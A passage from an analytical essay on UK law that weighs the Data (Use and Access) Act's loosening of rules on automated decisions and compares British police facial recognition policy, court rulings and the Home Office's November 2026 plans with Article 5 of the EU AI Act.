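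techUK's *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* makes a more practical case. The technology industry's trade body praised the bill for treating low-risk and high-risk uses differently. Businesses could automate personalised services, faster logins and initial credit checks more easily, while people facing a mortgage review or an employment decision would keep the right to information, a challenge and a human.

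The distinction is sensible, but the old law already drew one. A faster login rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect, so Article 22 would not normally have barred it. Credit checks are a more convincing example, since a business may not have known whether a preliminary refusal was serious enough for Article 22 to apply. The reform mainly affects serious decisions, and there techUK's case depends on the safeguards, as everyone else's does. *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (Maclean, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Information Commissioner of the time was also content with the bill and said that it "strikes a good balance".

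Opponents tried to amend the clause when a Lords committee debated it on 16 December 2024. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, backed a set of amendments, most of them tabled by Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat whose efforts Carlo had praised in her column. Knight argued that automated decisions should comply with the Equality Act by design, and that the people overseeing AI should not themselves be managed by algorithms (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Section 80 contains neither requirement. Big Brother Watch wanted Parliament to reject the clause altogether, but Parliament did not.

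The Public Law Project asked for less. It wanted the restriction in Article 22B to cover all significant decisions, a duty to give personal notice, and the removal of ministers' power to redefine significant effects. It also wanted a review to count as meaningful only if the reviewer had the competence, training and authority to change the decision. The Act includes none of these changes. The last request was awkward for the government because Baroness Jones had tabled the same standard as an amendment to the DPDI Bill when Labour was in opposition.

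### The regulator's guidance and the EU's decision

Much now depends on how the regulator interprets the Act. The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) in draft on 31 March 2026, with chapters on the safeguards and on what organisations must tell people, and closed its consultation on 29 May. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's functions with the same powers, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

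*AdTech 3.0* (2026), the Information Commission's Office's report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in mid-November, when the rules had been in force for nine months. The regulator also plans a statutory code of practice, which it would take into account when enforcing the law. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that it was collecting evidence on AI agents for that code until 20 November. A good code could settle what a lender has to tell a rejected applicant, but it could not restore the applicant's right to refuse an automated decision in advance, as Marcus and colleagues warned before the bill passed.

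Campaigners also objected on trade grounds. The EU allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, meaning essentially equivalent to its own. Marcus and colleagues feared that the reform would jeopardise the UK's adequacy status. Open Rights Group's *Briefing Data Use and Access Bill HoC Second Reading* (2025) predicted a challenge at the EU's Court of Justice and put the potential cost to the UK at £1 billion to £1.6 billion.

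The European Commission extended that status while it examined the new Act, and in December 2025 renewed it until December 2031. This counts against the campaigners' warning, but the Commission assesses a country's data protection as a whole, so the renewal does not mean that it found Articles 22A to 22D as protective as the old Article 22. The Court of Justice could still overturn the decision, as it has twice overturned arrangements for sending data to the United States.

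## Facial recognition and the comparison with the EU AI Act

Carlo contrasted the UK with the EU on 4 December 2025, as the Home Office opened its consultation on police facial recognition. "Laws in Europe protect the public against facial recognition mass surveillance," she said in a statement that Big Brother Watch published, whereas Britain was "an outlier in the democratic world". The group had already warned in a May 2023 briefing that the DPDI Bill would put the UK "completely out of step with the rest of Europe".

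She added that police cameras had scanned over 7 million innocent people in England and Wales in a year. The rounded figures from seven forces printed under her statement add up to just under 7 million. They count faces scanned, so a commuter who walks past a camera every week is counted many times, though the total is still large. Whether Britain is a legal outlier is a separate question, and the 2023 version of that claim rested on a fairly technical argument.

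### Whether an unmatched face is personal data

Big Brother Watch feared that the DPDI Bill's narrower definition of personal data might leave people unprotected if facial recognition cameras scanned their faces and found no match. It took this argument from Chris Pounder, a data protection specialist, who read the Bill as letting the operator scan those people without giving them an explanation or having a legal ground, and run the cameras "more or less in secret".

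The *Bridges* litigation gives some reason to doubt this. Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. The Divisional Court dismissed his claim in 2019 but agreed with him that the police were handling the personal data of everyone they scanned, matched or not, because the software has to tell each person apart from everyone else before it can rule them out. The judges said the technology extracts "unique information about an individual", in a passage that Big Brother Watch (2026) quoted to the Home Office.

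The worry was reasonable, because the 2019 judges were applying the old definition and the bill was meant to narrow it. A later court might still have applied the same reasoning to the new definition, and the clause would then have changed little for cameras. This no longer matters in practice, since Parliament left the new definition out of the 2025 Act.

The Court of Appeal's ruling of August 2020, which matters more to the present dispute, found that South Wales Police had given officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place cameras. The force had also assessed the data protection risks badly and had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. But the court rejected the argument that scanning Bridges had been disproportionate. Existing law could therefore restrain the police, but a force could answer the main criticism by writing a better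 policy, without using fewer cameras.

### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU bans. One of them is "real-time remote biometric identification" by police in places open to the public. This means identifying people at a distance, typically without their involvement, either live or after a delay too short to matter. Live facial recognition is the obvious example. The ban has three exceptions, and in each the use must be strictly necessary:

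- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state has to pass a law before its police can use any of the three exceptions, and it can allow only some of them or none. Police also need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In a real emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if approval is refused they must stop and delete the data.

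The Metropolitan Police count a crime as serious if an adult could get a year or more in prison for it, according to Big Brother Watch. Theft carries up to seven years in England, so a man wanted for repeated shoplifting would probably meet that definition. Police in France or Spain could not use live facial recognition to look for him, whatever his likely sentence, because ordinary theft is not on the EU AI Act's list of offences.

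Article 5 contains other biometric bans. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to sort people by race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation, with some exceptions for the police. The article also bans building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV.

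Britain has no express equivalent of the scraping ban, although data protection law may often have the same effect. Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO in 2022 about PimEyes, a website that lets anyone upload a photograph and search for the same face among billions of online images. The ICO declined to investigate, citing proceedings under way in Germany. In 2024 the journalism unit Liberty Investigates reported that the Metropolitan Police had accessed the site 2,337 times in three months.

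### Recorded footage and shops

The ban does not cover police who film a square and search the recording for faces the next day. The AI Act classes such searches as "high-risk", so they are lawful but come with duties, including human oversight and, for many searches for suspects, outside approval. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment passed that year postponed them to December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 5, so the ban on live scanning still applies, but for now the EU's new protection covers only part of police use of facial recognition.

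European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, thinks the ban is too weak. It wanted no exceptions for live scanning, and argued that searches of recordings can also deter people from visiting a lawyer or a gay bar. Enforcement is also a problem. Hungary's government passed a law allowing police to use facial recognition to identify people at LGBT events, which Big Brother Watch considers a breach of Article 5. If that is right, a binding EU ban did not stop a member state from passing a law that violates it.

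The ban also doesn't apply to shops, because it covers only law enforcement. Shops' use of facial recognition falls under EU data protection law instead, and the UK GDPR is still close to that law on this point. Enforcement has differed more. Spain's regulator fined a supermarket €2.52 million over facial recognition in 2021, and the Dutch regulator issued a formal warning to another. In Britain, Big Brother Watch complained in 2022 about the use of Facewatch's cameras in Southern Co-op stores. The ICO found in 2023 that Facewatch's policies broke data protection law, but it gave advice and took no further action.

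Big Brother Watch says that a Home Bargains shop later put a 62-year-old woman on a watchlist after wrongly accusing her of stealing 39 pence worth of paracetamol. Better enforcement of existing data protection law might have prevented that. The British and EU rules differ slightly, since British law has an express ground for using sensitive data to prevent or detect crime, which retailers can try to rely on. A British copy of Article 5 would not have helped her, because the Act leaves shops to data protection law. Big Brother Watch accepts this, and it asked the Home Office to go further than the EU and ban all mass scanning by private bodies.

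Page (2026) also argued in *Two cameras, two rules* that the new law should cover private users, since police and shops both scan people in public places. If only the police face strict limits, they have an incentive to rely on matches from private cameras. Greater Manchester Police secretly ran facial recognition at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre, for six months in 2018.

### Is Britain an outlier?

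Carlo is largely right about police use of live facial recognition. EU law bans it by default and requires someone outside the police to approve each exception, while British forces rely on general policing powers and policies they write themselves.

A claim about "the democratic world" is broader than one about "Europe", and harder to support. Big Brother Watch's own submission describes American immigration agents scanning people's faces in the street to check their immigration status. Those scans are handheld, so the UK could still be unusual in its use of fixed and van-mounted cameras, but the United States does not show much restraint in its use of facial recognition.

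In her December 2024 column, Carlo called UK laws "some of the most ill-equipped in Europe" against machine governance. That claim was weaker then than it is now. Article 22 was still in force in Britain, in nearly the same form as in the EU, and the AI Act's prohibitions did not apply until February 2025. The main difference was that the EU had a stricter law on the way and Britain had a looser one. Since then, those prohibitions have taken effect and Britain has relaxed its rules on automated decisions, so the gap she described now exists. However, she did not rank European countries, and a comparison with the EU leaves out the rest of Europe.

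### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

Carlo and Thompson's case concerned the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024, after the stop near London Bridge. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, the force reviewed its earlier rules once the legal action began and accepted that parts of them could suggest a "permissive approach". The new policy dropped broad categories that had let officers put victims, associates of wanted people and people at "risk of harm" on watchlists. The force also paid Thompson a settlement.

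In December 2025, Carlo complained that police can put victims of crime on watchlists. According to her own group, victims as a broad category could no longer be put on watchlists in London, though other forces may still have allowed this. She also said that police had used facial recognition for a decade without a "democratic or legal basis", but she did not argue in court that they lacked the power to use it.

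The claimants argued that the new policy was too vague. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with privacy only "in accordance with the law", which requires rules that people can find and understand and that prevent arbitrary use. The claimants said that officers could still set up cameras across large parts of London. The High Court disagreed in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The policy allows deployments only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present.

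The argument depended on how the police define hotspots. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) explains that the police lay a grid of hexagons over London and score each one on three years of crime data. Those in the top quarter for their local command area count as hotspots. Officers can also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants thought too subjective. The judges read it as the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge rather than one officer's hunch. They also noted that the number of people passing by is not a criterion.

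Big Brother Watch maintains that hotspots cover the "vast majority of the city" and cites its expert's evidence. The court did not test this estimate. It refused to admit the expert's reports because they dealt with the cameras' reach and effectiveness, which it did not need to decide.

The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the policy was proportionate, and they barely developed the argument about race, which Page calls a missed opportunity. The judges declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, calling this speculation. So the Metropolitan Police have shown that their rules are clear enough to be lawful, but not that the benefits justify scanning millions of faces. As of 5 December 2026, there was no known ruling on an appeal.

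This history gives some support to Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University, who thinks Britain's incremental approach, which tightens the rules as evidence and problems emerge, is better than a ban. In his submission to the Home Office, Gikay (2026) described blanket bans and moratoriums as the common proposals, and saw the consultation as a chance to weigh a wider range of views and the available evidence. The Court of Appeal found gaps in one force's policy. Another force wrote clearer criteria, and a further lawsuit led that force to narrow its watchlists. London's police can still use facial recognition to look for people whose offences fall outside any EU list.

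Learning this way puts the burden on the people the police scan or stop. Each correction came only after one of them was willing to spend years in court, and a force can rewrite its own policy later. Requiring prior approval would put that burden on the police, before they scan anyone. Gikay's argument is also stronger against a total ban than against Article 5, which has exceptions. Parliament could allow facial recognition for a short list of offences and extend the list if the evidence justified it.

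### The plans of November 2026

The Home Office responded on 4 November 2026. In its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), ministers promised a specific law on police use, an independent watchdog, and separate legal codes of practice for the police and for businesses, including shops. They conceded that the current rules form a "vast patchwork system". The data protection regulator had also asked for more specific legislation, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation on police use*. Carlo's side has more or less won the argument over whether Britain needs a statute for police facial recognition.

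Ministers remain enthusiastic about the technology, and their main evidence is a pilot in Croydon, south London. Between October 2025 and March 2026, police fixed cameras to street furniture there and made 173 arrests, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% on the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) adds that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, or roughly 2,700 for each arrest.

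The arrests are a benefit, particularly if some of those people had been avoiding the police for years. But the number of arrests does not show how many of those people officers would have found anyway by visiting their homes, how many arrests ended in a conviction, or what the same officers would have achieved on other work. The fall in crime is weak evidence without a comparison area, because crime may have been falling nearby too. The officers deployed with the cameras may also have deterred offenders by themselves.

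The Home Office also cited the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. If officers do not suspect convicted offenders of a listed crime, checking on them would not obviously fit any of the EU's three exceptions, though it may be a sensible use of police time.

The plans compare with Article 5 as follows:

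| | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Home Office announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban, with exceptions that each country may adopt | Permission, if use is "intelligence led and proportionate" |
| Whom police may seek | Suspects in listed crimes, certain victims, missing people, sources of grave threats | "Wanted people"; no list of offences |
| Approval | Judge or independent authority, normally in advance | No requirement for outside approval |
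| Enforcement | National regulators | New watchdog, which could seek a court injunction in extreme cases |
| Shops | Outside the ban; data protection law applies | Separate legal code |
| Emotion inference and face scraping | Banned, with narrow exceptions for emotion inference | No ban |

Britain's plans are broader than Article 5 in some respects. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the framework to other public bodies and similar technologies, and a code for shops would go beyond anything in the AI Act. But the announced rule on live police scanning is much looser. Officers would need to believe that wanted people "could be present", which will nearly always be true in a crowded part of London. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine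 (TechRadar, *Civil liberty groups say the UK police's live facial recognition tech is*), but that example does little to clarify whether they could use it for theft or minor assault.

Neither Carlo nor Big Brother Watch is known to have responded to the plans. After the April judgment, the group had called it "encouraging" that a legal framework would go before Parliament and "alarming" that ministers were expanding the technology at the same time. In June it urged the Metropolitan Police to stop using the cameras until Parliament had legislated.

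The group's February submission called for a complete ban on live scanning or, failing that, the EU's rules as a minimum. Under the fallback, police would need independent approval, specific intelligence linking the person to the place, and proof that they had tried less intrusive methods. They would not be allowed to use live cameras to look for victims, such as a kidnapped child, which Article 5 allows in some cases. The fallback would be looser than the EU "baseline" in one respect, because its suggested list of offences includes burglary and the EU's does not.

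William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of both technologies, welcomed the plans on 17 November. But his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would be, which safeguards would go into the Act and which into the code, and how the rules would be enforced against businesses. He expected the answers in the Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not yet put before Parliament. Those answers will determine how close Britain comes to the EU's position. The Metropolitan Police planned to have static cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year.
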